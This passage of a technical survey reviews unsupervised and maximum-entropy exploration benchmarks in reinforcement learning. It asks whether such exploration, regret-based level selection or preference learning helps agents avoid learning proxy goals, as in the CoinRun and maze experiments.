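Lee and colleagues also estimated the state entropy of the pretrained policies. SEMDICE had the highest entropy on the walker and the arm, and close to the highest on the quadruped. On the walker, RND, Disagreement and ProtoRL eventually reached similar entropy, but took nearly 2 million steps, compared with about 100,000 for SEMDICE. The highest-entropy policy was thus not the best starting point for the tasks, although higher entropy may still have helped SEMDICE beat the other entropy methods. All the agents used smaller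 networks than in the original benchmark, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the tables above.

### World models come close to solving it from images

Rajeswar and colleagues achieved 93.6% from images. Their agent learns a world model, a neural network that summarizes each image in a compact internal state and predicts how actions will change that state. The agent can then practise using these predictions instead of the environment. They built it on Dreamer, an existing world-model agent, and pretrained it for 2 million frames.

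The improvement came in several stages:

| Agent | Average score from images |
|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no pretraining | 18% |
| Dreamer, no pretraining | 28% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore (disagreement with a world model) | 77% |
| Plan2Explore with selective transfer | 83% |
| Plan2Explore with selective transfer and planning | 89% |
| Latent Bayesian Surprise with both | 94% |

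Plan2Explore gives the agent much the same exploration reward as Disagreement but adds a world model, and it scored almost twice as high. World models also made longer pretraining useful for all three types of exploration method.

One reason, Rajeswar and colleagues suggest, is that an agent like URLB's carries over a policy and a critic, the network that predicts future reward. Both are pretrained on the intrinsic reward, which disappears when the task begins. A world model instead learns how the environment works, which stays the same from one task to the next.

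"Selective transfer" means the agent keeps only the pretrained networks likely to help with the task. It always keeps the world model and discards the critic, because pretrained critics made performance worse. It keeps the policy for the walker and quadruped, where rewards are frequent, but not for the arm. URLB's standard procedure keeps all the networks, so some of the poor results from 2021 may be due to how agents adapted to the tasks rather than a failure to explore.

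The planning method, Dyna-MPC, chooses each action in 12 rounds. The agent samples 512 short action sequences, adds some from its learned policy, and predicts the outcomes with the world model. It keeps the 64 best and samples new ones close to them for the next round. After the last round, it takes the first action of the resulting plan.

The last improvement, about 5 points, came from changing the exploration reward to Latent Bayesian Surprise, which rewards the agent when a new image greatly changes the model's estimate of the current state. Selective transfer and planning together added 12 points. None of the agents in the table maximizes state entropy, so the 93.6% is evidence that pretraining a world model helps, but not that visiting states evenly does. In the wider comparison, exploration rewards based on entropy or prediction worked better on the walker and quadruped, but skill learning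 and even random actions worked better on the arm.

The 93.6% is relative to a Dreamer agent trained on each task for 2 million frames, while the 39% for Disagreement is relative to URLB's own reference agents. The choice of reference makes little difference, since the best agent averages 95% across tasks when measured against URLB's reference scores. It did worst on the walker and quadruped running tasks, where it reached 75% and 72% of those scores.

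### Testing the data instead of the policy

A URLB agent starts each task with an empty replay buffer. It keeps what its networks learned during exploration but loses the data it collected, even though reward-free exploration is meant to produce that data.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, introduced ExORL, which tests exploration data directly. An agent explores without a reward and stores its transitions. The researchers then relabel the data by calculating the reward each transition would have earned on a new task. Finally, an algorithm learns a policy from the relabelled data without further contact with the environment, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The researchers can relabel the same transitions for standing, walking and running.

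Ordinary learning algorithms often fail offline because they overestimate the value of actions that the data do not contain. An online agent would try such an action and discover its mistake, but an offline learner cannot. Researchers have therefore designed specialized algorithms that stay close to the actions in the data. Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms matched or outperformed these when trained on exploratory data. A likely reason is that exploratory data include many bad actions along with their consequences, so the learner has to guess the value of fewer actions.

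### A method with a guarantee against entropy maximization

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* compares several exploration methods in this way. It also introduces a new one, GFA-RFE, whose theoretical version has a guarantee for every reward. The agent explores actions whose value its past data leave uncertain. For a state-action pair x, it measures the uncertainty as

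D²(x) = max (f₁(x) − f₂(x))² / (λ + Σᵢ (f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ))²/σᵢ²),

where the maximum is over all pairs of candidate value functions f₁ and f₂, the xᵢ are the pairs already in the data, and λ is a small constant. The σᵢ² are estimates of how noisy each past sample is, so noisy samples count for less.

Suppose there are only two candidate functions, which differ by 0.01 on each of 100 past samples but by 0.7 on an untried action. With λ = 0.01 and every σᵢ = 1, the uncertainty for that action is 0.49/0.02, or 24.5. After the agent has tried it ten times, the uncertainty falls to 0.49/4.92, or about 0.1, and the agent has little reason to try it again. Under this reward, a state can be worth visiting even if the agent has been there often, as long as its value is still uncertain.

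If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy for any reward is on the order of

H² · log N · dim/ε²,

where H is the episode length, N is the number of functions needed to approximate every candidate function, and dim measures how many informative samples it takes to tell the candidates apart. The proof assumes that the candidates include the correct function at each step of planning.

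The version tested replaces D with the variance among several neural networks that each estimate future reward. The guarantee doesn't cover this version. The experiments used URLB's walker and quadruped, with coordinates as input and eight runs per task. All the methods collected data without a reward, then trained offline on relabelled data.

| Task | GFA-RFE | APT | Disagreement | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
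| Walker flip | 554 | 523 | 570 | 507 |
| Walker run | 339 | 304 | 340 | 306 |
| Walker stand | 925 | 891 | 726 | 750 |
| Walker walk | 826 | 772 | 851 | 709 |
| Quadruped run | 460 | 452 | 524 | 522 |
| Quadruped jump | 719 | 740 | 829 | 790 |
| Quadruped stand | 867 | 910 | 953 | 940 |
| Quadruped walk | 726 | 680 | 720 | 820 |
| Average | 677 | 659 | 689 | 668 |

GFA-RFE scored higher than APT on six of the eight tasks, but many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On quadruped running, for instance, GFA-RFE scored 460 and APT scored 452, with standard deviations of 36 and 49. Disagreement was the best method on six tasks, and GFA-RFE was best only on walker standing. Overall, GFA-RFE, which was inspired by a guarantee, did about as well as APT, which maximizes entropy. Disagreement is simpler and has no such guarantee, but did slightly better than both.

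The ranking also differs from the one for fine-tuning. On the same eight tasks, Disagreement averaged 423 points when Laskin, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned its pretrained networks, which was below the 441 for no pretraining. When a new policy learned offline from Disagreement's data, it averaged 689, the highest of any method tested. APT averaged 679 with fine-tuning and 659 offline.

Different research groups ran the two experiments with different training procedures, so the absolute scores are only roughly comparable, but the change is too large to ignore. A method can collect excellent data and still produce a policy that is a poor starting point.

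### Using exploration data without more training

Offline reinforcement learning still requires new training for each reward. Zero-shot methods try to avoid this by doing all the training in advance, so the agent can act on a new reward almost at once.

One approach uses successor features. The agent describes each state by a list of features φ(s), such as forward speed and the height of its torso. For each action, it learns the expected discounted sum of future features, ψ(s, a). If a task's reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s), the action's value is w · ψ(s, a). Suppose these sums are 40 for speed and 60 for height. The action is worth 40 for a task that rewards only speed and 60 for one that rewards only height.

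These sums depend on the policy the agent follows afterwards, so the agent has to learn a family of policies for different weights. Given a few states labelled with rewards, it can then estimate the weights by linear regression and choose the matching policy. APS does this, although in URLB the agent then fine-tunes the chosen policy. Rajeswar and colleagues suggest that successor features might allow faster or zero-shot adaptation.

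Another experiment tested zero-shot planning with a world model. The agents explored with Plan2Explore, and a separate network learned to predict the task reward from the exploration data. The agents then planned in the world model without further training. This generally worked better than training from scratch for 100,000 frames, but performance was still weak. Another 100,000 frames in the environment improved it considerably.

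To find out why, Rajeswar and colleagues measured how much the world model's predictions changed during those extra frames in the states that an expert policy visits. Zero-shot planning tended to do worse, relative to planning with the updated model, on tasks where the predictions changed more (correlation −0.62). This suggests that 2 million frames of exploration had left gaps in the data about states that mattered for the tasks. Neither successor features nor a world model can reliably predict the results of behaviour that is missing from the data.

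### What the scores leave out

Fine-tuning scores measure how quickly an agent learns a few chosen tasks, not how much of the state space it covers. The arm has only four target positions, so an agent could ignore a region away from all of them without lowering its score. On the walker's standing task, an agent with no pretraining already reaches 91% of full performance, which leaves little room for exploration to help.

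The benchmark's pretraining is also too short to show whether an agent can find rare states. An episode lasts 1,000 steps for the walker and quadruped, so 2 million steps of pretraining are 2,000 episodes. If the best policy for reaching some state succeeds once in 10,000 episodes, an agent that followed that policy throughout pretraining would have only an 18% chance of reaching the state. Reaching it would also hardly affect the agent's average score.

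Laskin and colleagues considered measuring the diversity of the data directly but left it out because they found it hard to do in a general way. Offline tests come closer to measuring diversity, since gaps in the data can lower the final score, but they detect only the gaps that matter for the chosen rewards. A benchmark of eight or twelve tasks therefore cannot test the guarantee for reward-free exploration, which covers every reward.

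An agent can even do well at a task without exploring. Laskin, Liu and colleagues compared two versions of an environment with a one-legged hopping robot. In one, episodes ended when the robot lost its balance, and an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step learned to stand and balance. It earned more task reward than DIAYN or ICM. In the other, episodes had a fixed length, as in URLB, and the agent learned almost nothing from the same reward. Ending an episode after a fall gives the agent information about the task, so results from such environments can overstate how well unsupervised methods work.

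The scores also do not measure damage. Laskin and colleagues warn that agents trained without a task reward may behave in ways their designers did not intend, and that robots could harm themselves or their surroundings while exploring.

URLB agents explore almost exactly the same environment in which they later perform the tasks. Rajeswar and colleagues call this one of the benchmark's main limitations. They tested their agent on altered versions of the walking tasks, which kept the same goal but had delayed and noisy actions and legs of different lengths. The agent pretrained in the original environment still did better than one that trained from scratch for the same 100,000 frames. With mild or moderate changes, the pretrained quadruped also did better than one that had trained on the altered task for 1 million frames.

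## Does the exploration reach states where a goal and its proxy come apart?

Disagreement states are those in which the intended goal and a proxy call for different behaviour. Maximum-entropy exploration helps most when an agent could easily reach these states but stays away because its reward draws it elsewhere. If the states are so rare that even a wide-ranging agent seldom finds them, the benefit depends heavily on which entropy the agent maximizes. If the training environments don't contain them, maximum-entropy exploration cannot help.

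### States the agent avoids

As an agent learns to earn a reward, it settles on a few routes and stops visiting other places. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* how this can teach it a proxy. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze, then heads right, where there is a green goal and a purple one. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

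Once the agent has learned to go up on green and down on purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. It can follow the rule "go to the goal at the end of this path" and still earn full reward on its usual routes.

Suau and colleagues tested whether agents learn this rule by training them with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then putting ice in the middle of the maze. The ice made agents slide from one path to the other, a move they could also have chosen to make in the original maze. The average return over ten trials fell because agents that had slid off their usual path could no longer choose the correct goal. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes failures like these, which occur on unfamiliar routes through the same environment, from failures caused by new rewards, observations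 or transitions.

Visiting states equally often would help here. If an agent spends equal time in every combination of signal and location, then after the start it spends about half its time on the path that does not match its signal. The habit leads to the wrong goal in those states, so training there would penalize it.

This works only if the remembered signal is part of the state. The entropy of the two together is

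H(signal, location) = H(location) + H(signal | location).

If both signals are equally common, an agent that always goes up on green and down on purple divides its time equally between the paths, so maximizing the entropy of location alone gives it no reason to change. After the start, the second term is zero for this agent and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for one that takes each path equally often regardless of the signal. Leaving the signal out of the state description therefore removes the incentive to visit states where the goal and its proxy differ, just as an encoder that merges states can.

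When the agent explores also matters. Suau and colleagues' agents tried many actions early in training, before their routes narrowed. An agent that explores widely in pretraining and then trains only on a task reward could narrow in the same way and pick up the same habit. In the URLB benchmark, for instance, the agent starts each task with an empty replay buffer, so its training data doesn't include the unusual states from pretraining unless it visits them again.

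One remedy is to start the main, reward-seeking agent from unusual places throughout training. *Explore-Go* (2024) does this in Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. In each episode, a separate agent first explores for up to 200 steps, and the main agent trains only on what happens afterwards. The exploring agent's reward is prediction error from random network distillation, so the experiment does not test state-entropy maximization. The main agent gets less training data from the same number of steps, which may explain why it learns more slowly.

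### Rare states

Suppose that the only disagreement state is the garden behind the door that rarely opens, from the earlier example. If an agent reaches the garden with probability p in each episode, it misses it in all of 10,000 episodes with probability

(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000p).

The table applies this to the exact optimum of each objective. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of at least one visit.

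| What the agent maximizes | Chance of missing the garden in 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the garden | practically 0 | 59 |
| Uniform cross-entropy | 0.7% | 6,000 |
| Rényi entropy of order 0.1 | 2% | 8,000 |
| Rényi entropy of order 0.5 | 55% | 50,000 |
| Shannon entropy of state-action pairs | 87% | 210,000 |
| Shannon entropy of the final state | practically 100% | 6 × 10²⁰ |

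Over 10,000 episodes, the designers will probably see the disagreement with some objectives and almost certainly miss it with others. Even maximizing Rényi entropy of order 0.5, which gave the best exploration in Zhang and colleagues' room experiments, misses the garden more often than not. An agent using uniform cross-entropy nearly always finds it, but visits it only about five times in all 10,000 episodes.

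Disagreements between a goal and its proxy can also be rare because several conditions must hold at once. Suppose a household robot's proxy goal fails only when m yes-or-no features have specific values, such as a certain door being open and a certain light being off. These features have 2ᵐ combinations, so an agent that visits all combinations equally often reaches the one where the proxy fails about once in 2ᵐ visits. That is once in 1,024 visits for ten features and about once in a million for twenty. With twenty features, 10,000 independent visits have only about a 1% chance of including that combination.

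Better coverage cannot fix this, because the agent's visits are already perfectly even. If the robot can change each feature in one step, it could set up any given combination in at most m steps, but only if it knew which one to try. A designer who suspects a particular proxy can therefore find the disagreement far faster than an agent that treats all combinations alike. Features that don't affect the disagreement do not add to the wait.

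Other states where the goal and its proxy disagree are rare because of how the designers generate environments. If 1% of a mouse's mazes have the cheese away from the corner, every policy encounters such a maze in 1% of its episodes. Exploration can change what the mouse does in those mazes but not how often it is placed in one.

### States that training lacks

The best-known experiments on proxy goals used training environments with no states where the goal and its proxy clearly diverged. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues adapted several Procgen games, trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of each, and then moved or replaced the goal. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode.

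| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | One yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
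| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The 100,000 CoinRun training levels had different layouts and obstacles, and the agent learned to handle them. But the coin was always at the end of the level, and the cheese in Maze I's training levels was always in the corner, so the agent could not have found either one elsewhere however much it explored.

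In Maze II, even the intended goal is unclear, because a reward for reaching yellow lines does not determine whether the agent should pursue the colour or the shape. The designers would have to decide that before they could identify any state where the goal and its proxy differ.

Keys and Chests is less obvious because the agent changes the number of keys and chests as it plays. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Opening one removes one chest and one key, so the difference between the two numbers never changes. If a level starts with five keys and ten chests, there will always be five more chests than keys, counting the keys the agent carries. The test levels expose the proxy with a surplus of keys, which no behaviour can produce in a level that starts with more chests.

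The two goals also differ in the training levels, but more mildly. An agent that has one key and is standing next to a chest can open it at once or fetch another key first. A delay makes the reward worth slightly less, so the best action can depend on which goal the agent has. These states are easy to reach, but the agent loses little by choosing the wrong action in them, because it needs all the keys eventually.

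Even in CoinRun, there was more than one proxy. The agent's critic, which predicts future reward, gave high values near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, which suggests the proxy "reach the end wall". The policy seems to have learned "move right", because the agent went straight through the end wall in all 114 trials when Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. Testing which proxy the agent follows therefore requires a level with a permeable wall, since moving the coin only distinguishes the two proxies from the intended goal.

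When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. Randomizing the coin's position added cases to training where the goal and its proxy differ, although these were rare. If every episode had lasted 1,000 steps, 200 million steps would have included about 4,000 episodes with a randomly placed coin, so the agent did not need special exploration to encounter them.

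How much the goal and its proxy differ matters, as well as how often. In another version of Maze I, the cheese was placed randomly within a region around the corner. As this region grew, agents did better in fully random mazes, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner gets close to the cheese anyway, so it loses little reward.

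### Choosing levels by regret

If designers control which levels an agent trains on, they can look for levels where it does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by measuring regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent's policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level and V is the expected return for the intended goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a low average regret if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, but in one of those rare mazes its regret can be close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversary that picks levels with high regret will therefore choose mazes that expose the proxy, even if nobody has thought of the proxy in advance.

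Standard training maximizes the average return over a fixed set of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimizes the policy's regret when an adversary chooses the levels.

Two theorems compare these objectives. In some levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can get a return more than C below the best. Let α be the share of these levels in training and β their share in deployment. The other levels do not distinguish the goals. Suppose training can find only a policy within ε of the best value of its objective.

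If α is at most ε, standard training may produce a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short on the intended goal. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.8, the shortfall exceeds 0.8. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not predict which acceptable policy training will find.

With minimax regret, the shortfall is at most ε, or 0.02 in the example, for any mix of levels from the same set. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on average over any mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be an approximate minimax-regret policy.

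The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any relevant level and the reward is correct in that level. It also assumes the agent can see which level it is in. If part of the level is hidden, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The last was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. The share of levels that separated the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing levels:

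- Domain randomization draws new levels from the fixed training mix.
- Prioritized level replay stores up to 4,096 levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them repeatedly.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could change walls and starting positions but not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals.

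Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. One version of each regret method calculated this return exactly with a search algorithm, while the other used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

Domain randomization taught the mouse to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. An episode lasted at most 128 steps, so the 200 million steps of training included at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, the mouse must have encountered some 15,000 of them, and it still learned to go to the corner. An agent can therefore visit states where the goal and its proxy differ thousands of times without learning the right goal, if those states are a small enough part of its training. By comparison, an agent that maximizes uniform cross-entropy reaches the garden in only 0.05% of its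 episodes.

All the regret methods learned the intended goal at a 1% share, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments even at 0.001%. On the dish task, domain randomization still failed after 1.5 billion training steps at low shares where most regret methods succeeded within 200 million.

The methods had several failures too:

- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the levels that separate the goals, so the agent seldom achieves a high return by chance. Its best past return is then too low, which makes its regret look small.
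- Some trained policies had blind spots. In tests on 122 copies of one maze with the cheese in different places, certain positions still led to failure.
- When no training level separated the goals, neither prioritized replay nor the main version of ACCEL could find one. A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese did learn the intended goal from the same starting levels.

High regret is also different from low return. An unsolvable maze has low return but zero regret, because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize the agent's return instead of maximizing regret, it filled about 80% of its store with unsolvable mazes in most runs, and the agent learned almost nothing.

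Minimax regret and maximum entropy could be used together, since minimax regret changes which levels an agent sees and maximum entropy changes where it goes within them. Only minimax regret requires the intended reward during training.

Designers could also sample the levels themselves evenly. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any open cell, it will be away from the corner in more than 99% of mazes. This works because whether the goal and the proxy disagree depends on a single feature of the level. If it depended on a particular combination of twenty yes-or-no settings, the designers would again need about a million levels to expect one that shows the disagreement. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody has studied training methods that maximize the diversity of levels as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

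### Exploring unfamiliar levels

In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) used maximum-entropy exploration to help agents handle new Procgen levels. They first trained agents to visit a wide range of states within each episode, using a nearest-neighbour reward and a memory of the episode so far. These agents explored new levels almost as well as the ones they had trained on. The table shows the share of training return that agents trained on 200 levels lost on new levels.

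| Game | Trained on the game's reward | Trained on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

The entropy agents had a smaller loss in all of the 16 games except Ninja. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorize the rewarded route through each training level, whereas exploration is more varied and harder to memorize. An entropy-maximizing policy also contains no information about the reward, so it cannot overfit to the reward.

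The full method, ExpGen, combines the exploring policy with ten policies trained on the game's reward. When enough of the ten agree on an action (six in Maze), the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps to try to reach a state where enough of the ten agree again.

With 200 training levels, ExpGen scored 8.3 out of 10 on new mazes, compared with 5.6 for a single reward-trained policy. In Heist, a game of keys and locks, the scores were 7.4 and 2.4. In Maze, an agent that took random actions when the ten policies disagreed scored only 6.2, so purposeful exploration helped. ExpGen helped much less in some other games. In BigFish it scored 6.0, while a method that teaches the agent to ignore irrelevant visual differences scored 18.5.

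These results concern competence, because the goal had the same relation to the rest of the level in training and testing. An agent that fails in a new maze may just be lost. If the cheese had always been in the corner during training, all ten policies would probably have learned to go there. They would then agree even in a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, so ExpGen would not explore and would go to the corner more reliably than before.

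If some of the policies had learned the intended goal and others the proxy, they would disagree at junctions where the two require different actions. ExpGen would explore there, which could at least delay following the proxy. But while exploring a new level, it receives no reward that could identify the right policies.

Zisselman and colleagues found that in Maze, where reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the agent from collecting more exploration reward, the maximum-entropy policy learns to visit every reachable place except the goal. This could limit its use for separating goals. A mouse that explored this way could find the corner empty, which is evidence against the proxy, but it would never eat the cheese. Fixed-length episodes, as in reward-free exploration, remove the incentive to avoid the goal.

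### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test directly whether maximum-entropy exploration prevents an agent from learning a proxy goal. ExpGen's method comes closest, but its tests do not distinguish an agent that has learned the goal from one that has learned a proxy. The experiments that do make this distinction change the training levels but not how the agent explores.

The two-coloured maze of Suau and colleagues would be a good first test because the states where the goal and its proxy differ are easy to reach, so exploration should help there if it helps anywhere. Researchers could train two agents for the same number of steps, one on reward alone and the other partly on data from an entropy-maximizing policy, labelled with the task reward. They could then make both agents slide from one path to the other. CoinRun with the coin always at the end would serve as a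 control, since exploration should make no difference there. CoinRun with the coin moved in a small share of levels would test whether more varied behaviour within a level can make up for a shortage of informative levels.

The tests would have to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that fails to act competently. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it missed the coin but reached the end. They also tried a more general measure in a 20 × 20 grid, comparing how well they could predict the agent's path by assuming it was heading for some cell or by assuming it was following a simple rule with no goal.

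The first explanation was millions of times more likely when the agent went competently to the wrong place, while the second was more likely when the agent wandered at random until it reached a memorized route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### When disagreement states are dangerous

An agent should not freely visit some of the states that best distinguish a goal from its proxy. Suppose a delivery robot's proxy is to take the shortest route, which differs from the intended goal only when someone is standing in the way. Maximizing entropy would reward the robot for driving at people, because it would otherwise rarely visit those states.

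One approach is to maximize entropy subject to a limit on danger. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, give each state-action pair a cost c(s, a) and limit the average cost to c_max. Their method minimizes

−H(d) + β max(0, Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) − c_max)²,

where d is the distribution over state-action pairs and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent exceeds the limit by x, its reward for each pair becomes

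−log d(s, a) − 2β x c(s, a),

apart from a constant. When x is zero or negative, the penalty disappears and only the entropy reward remains.

Suppose an agent can divide its time freely among 100 states, ten of which are hazardous and have a cost of 1. The agent may spend at most 1% of its time in hazardous states but currently spends 3% there, or 0.3% in each. Ignoring actions, the entropy reward for a hazardous state is 5.8. With β = 100, the penalty is 2 × 100 × 0.02 = 4, which leaves a net reward of 1.8. A safe state gets about 1.1% of the visits and has a reward of 4.5, so the agent shifts its time towards the safe states.

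Under the best distribution within the limit, the agent spends 0.1% of its time in each hazardous state, compared with 1% without the limit. If one of these is the only state where the goal and its proxy disagree, the safety limit makes the agent visit it a tenth as often. With a limit of zero, the agent would never visit it during training.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, in environments with a finite number of states and actions, the final policy comes close to both the best permitted entropy and the cost limit. Earlier guarantees for comparable policy-gradient methods covered only averages over training, so overly cautious policies could offset ones that broke the limit. Yang and Spaan had previously proposed constrained entropy maximization for safe exploration, but without a convergence guarantee. Wolf and colleagues tested their method in a grid world and on two tasks with continuous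 states and actions.

The method does not make learning itself safe. The limit applies to an average, so the agent may still enter hazardous states, and the penalty starts only after the agent exceeds the limit. Designers can avoid real damage by training in a simulator, if it reproduces the dangerous situations accurately enough.

The method can also limit how far the agent's state visits depart from an expert's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if the agent ever visits a state that the expert never visits. So if a careful expert always avoids a state where the goal and its proxy disagree, the agent must avoid it too, however loose the limit.

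*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lets the agent explore only where its probability of being able to return meets a level set by the designers. In one grid world, squares have different heights, which the agent learns as it goes. An ordinary explorer soon gets stuck. The safe explorer at first refuses a harmless move, then makes it after seeing more of the map. In another grid, exploration bonuses are much higher to the east. An agent that must be certain of returning never goes there, while one with a slightly lower requirement does. If the states where the goal and its proxy disagree are in the east, only the agent that accepts some risk of not returning can find them.

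## Once those states are reached, what is needed to tell the goal from the proxy?

Visiting a disagreement state teaches an agent how the environment works there, but not which goal its designers intended. Suppose a mouse exploring without a reward reaches an empty corner while the cheese is somewhere else. It would see the same things whether the designers wanted it to reach the cheese or the corner. If the two goals were equally likely before the visit, they are equally likely after it, however many times the mouse returns.

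Evidence about the goal has to come from a reward, a demonstration or a person's judgement. Researchers often show people two recordings of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The usual model of the answers, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers the first recording with probability

1/(1 + exp(G₂ − G₁)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two recordings under the goal the person has in mind. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1, and the recordings show a mouse reaching the cheese and a mouse reaching the empty corner. A person who cares about cheese picks the first with probability 73%, and a person who cares about corners picks it with probability 27%. One answer in favour of the cheese raises the probability of that goal from 50% to 73%, and five in a row raise it to 99.3%.

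Good coverage can therefore help in three ways. First, it lets the agent learn the transition probabilities, which requires no human input and is all that reward-free exploration guarantees. Second, it gives people more varied behaviour to judge, which helps to identify the reward. Third, it provides training data from states where following the proxy is a mistake, although these data can correct the policy only once they are labelled with the right reward.

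### Varied behaviour for people to compare

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, use state entropy for the second of these purposes. An untrained robot moves at random, so early recordings cover few states and are hard to judge. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with a nearest-neighbour entropy reward.
2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips, and a neural network learns a reward that fits the answers.
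3. The agent recalculates the reward of every stored transition, including those from the exploration phase.
4. The agent trains on the relabelled data. It then repeats steps 2 to 4.

The experiments tested each part's contribution on a simulated quadruped that had to learn to walk from 1,400 comparisons, with ten runs per version. Relabelling the stored data improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning and raised final performance. Exploration also helped an older preference-based method on the quadruped and the walker. A program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons, so these tests do not measure how much easier varied clips are for people to judge.

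In a separate test with human teachers, the walker's hand-written reward turned out to be a proxy. An agent trained on it got the maximum score by walking on one leg, while an agent trained on 200 human comparisons walked on both. The result shows the value of human judgement, but the test did not vary the exploration. The exploration phase also lasts only the equivalent of ten 1,000-step episodes, so it cannot be expected to find rare states.

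*LEMUR* (2026) still begins with the same kind of entropy reward before asking several teachers about different objectives. *SENIOR* (2025) instead rewards the agent for visiting states that are both unfamiliar and of a kind people have preferred so far. The agent wastes less effort on useless behaviour, but it could also avoid bad states in which a person's answer would expose a proxy.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

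PEBBLE does not guarantee that its clips will be informative. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a method, REGIME, that does. They assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, with unknown weights.

REGIME first learns the transition probabilities by reward-free exploration. It then looks for pairs of policies whose expected features differ in ways that earlier pairs do not cover. If x is the difference in expected features, REGIME picks the pair with the largest

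xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x,

where Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ each time REGIME picks a pair. Only after it has run all the chosen policies does it ask people to compare the results. It then finds the weights that best explain the answers and plans for the resulting reward.

For example, suppose the two features are "reached the cheese" and "reached the corner", and the mouse can choose between a maze with the cheese in the corner and a maze with it elsewhere. Comparing a mouse that gets cheese from the corner with one that stays put gives x = (1, 1). Comparing a mouse that gets cheese elsewhere with one that goes to an empty corner gives x = (1, −1). If Σ starts as the identity matrix, both pairs score 2. After ten comparisons of the first pair, its score falls to 0.095, while the second pair still scores 2. REGIME therefore chooses the second pair, which separates the goal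 from the proxy, without being told what either is.

This works because both features are on the list and the mouse can choose its maze. If the designers assign mazes at random and only 1% have the cheese elsewhere, the expected features of two policies can differ in the (1, −1) direction by at most 0.01 each, so evidence accumulates much more slowly.

To come within ε of the best policy, REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, the episode length and the sizes of the features and weights. In an environment with S states and A actions, it also needs about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of runs. If d is fixed, adding states means more exploration for the agent but no more questions for people to answer. With 1,000 states, two actions, ten features and κ = 5, the bound on pairs of runs is about 8,000 times the bound on comparisons. But if the designers know so little that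 they give every state-action pair its own feature, then d = SA, and the number of comparisons also grows with the number of states.

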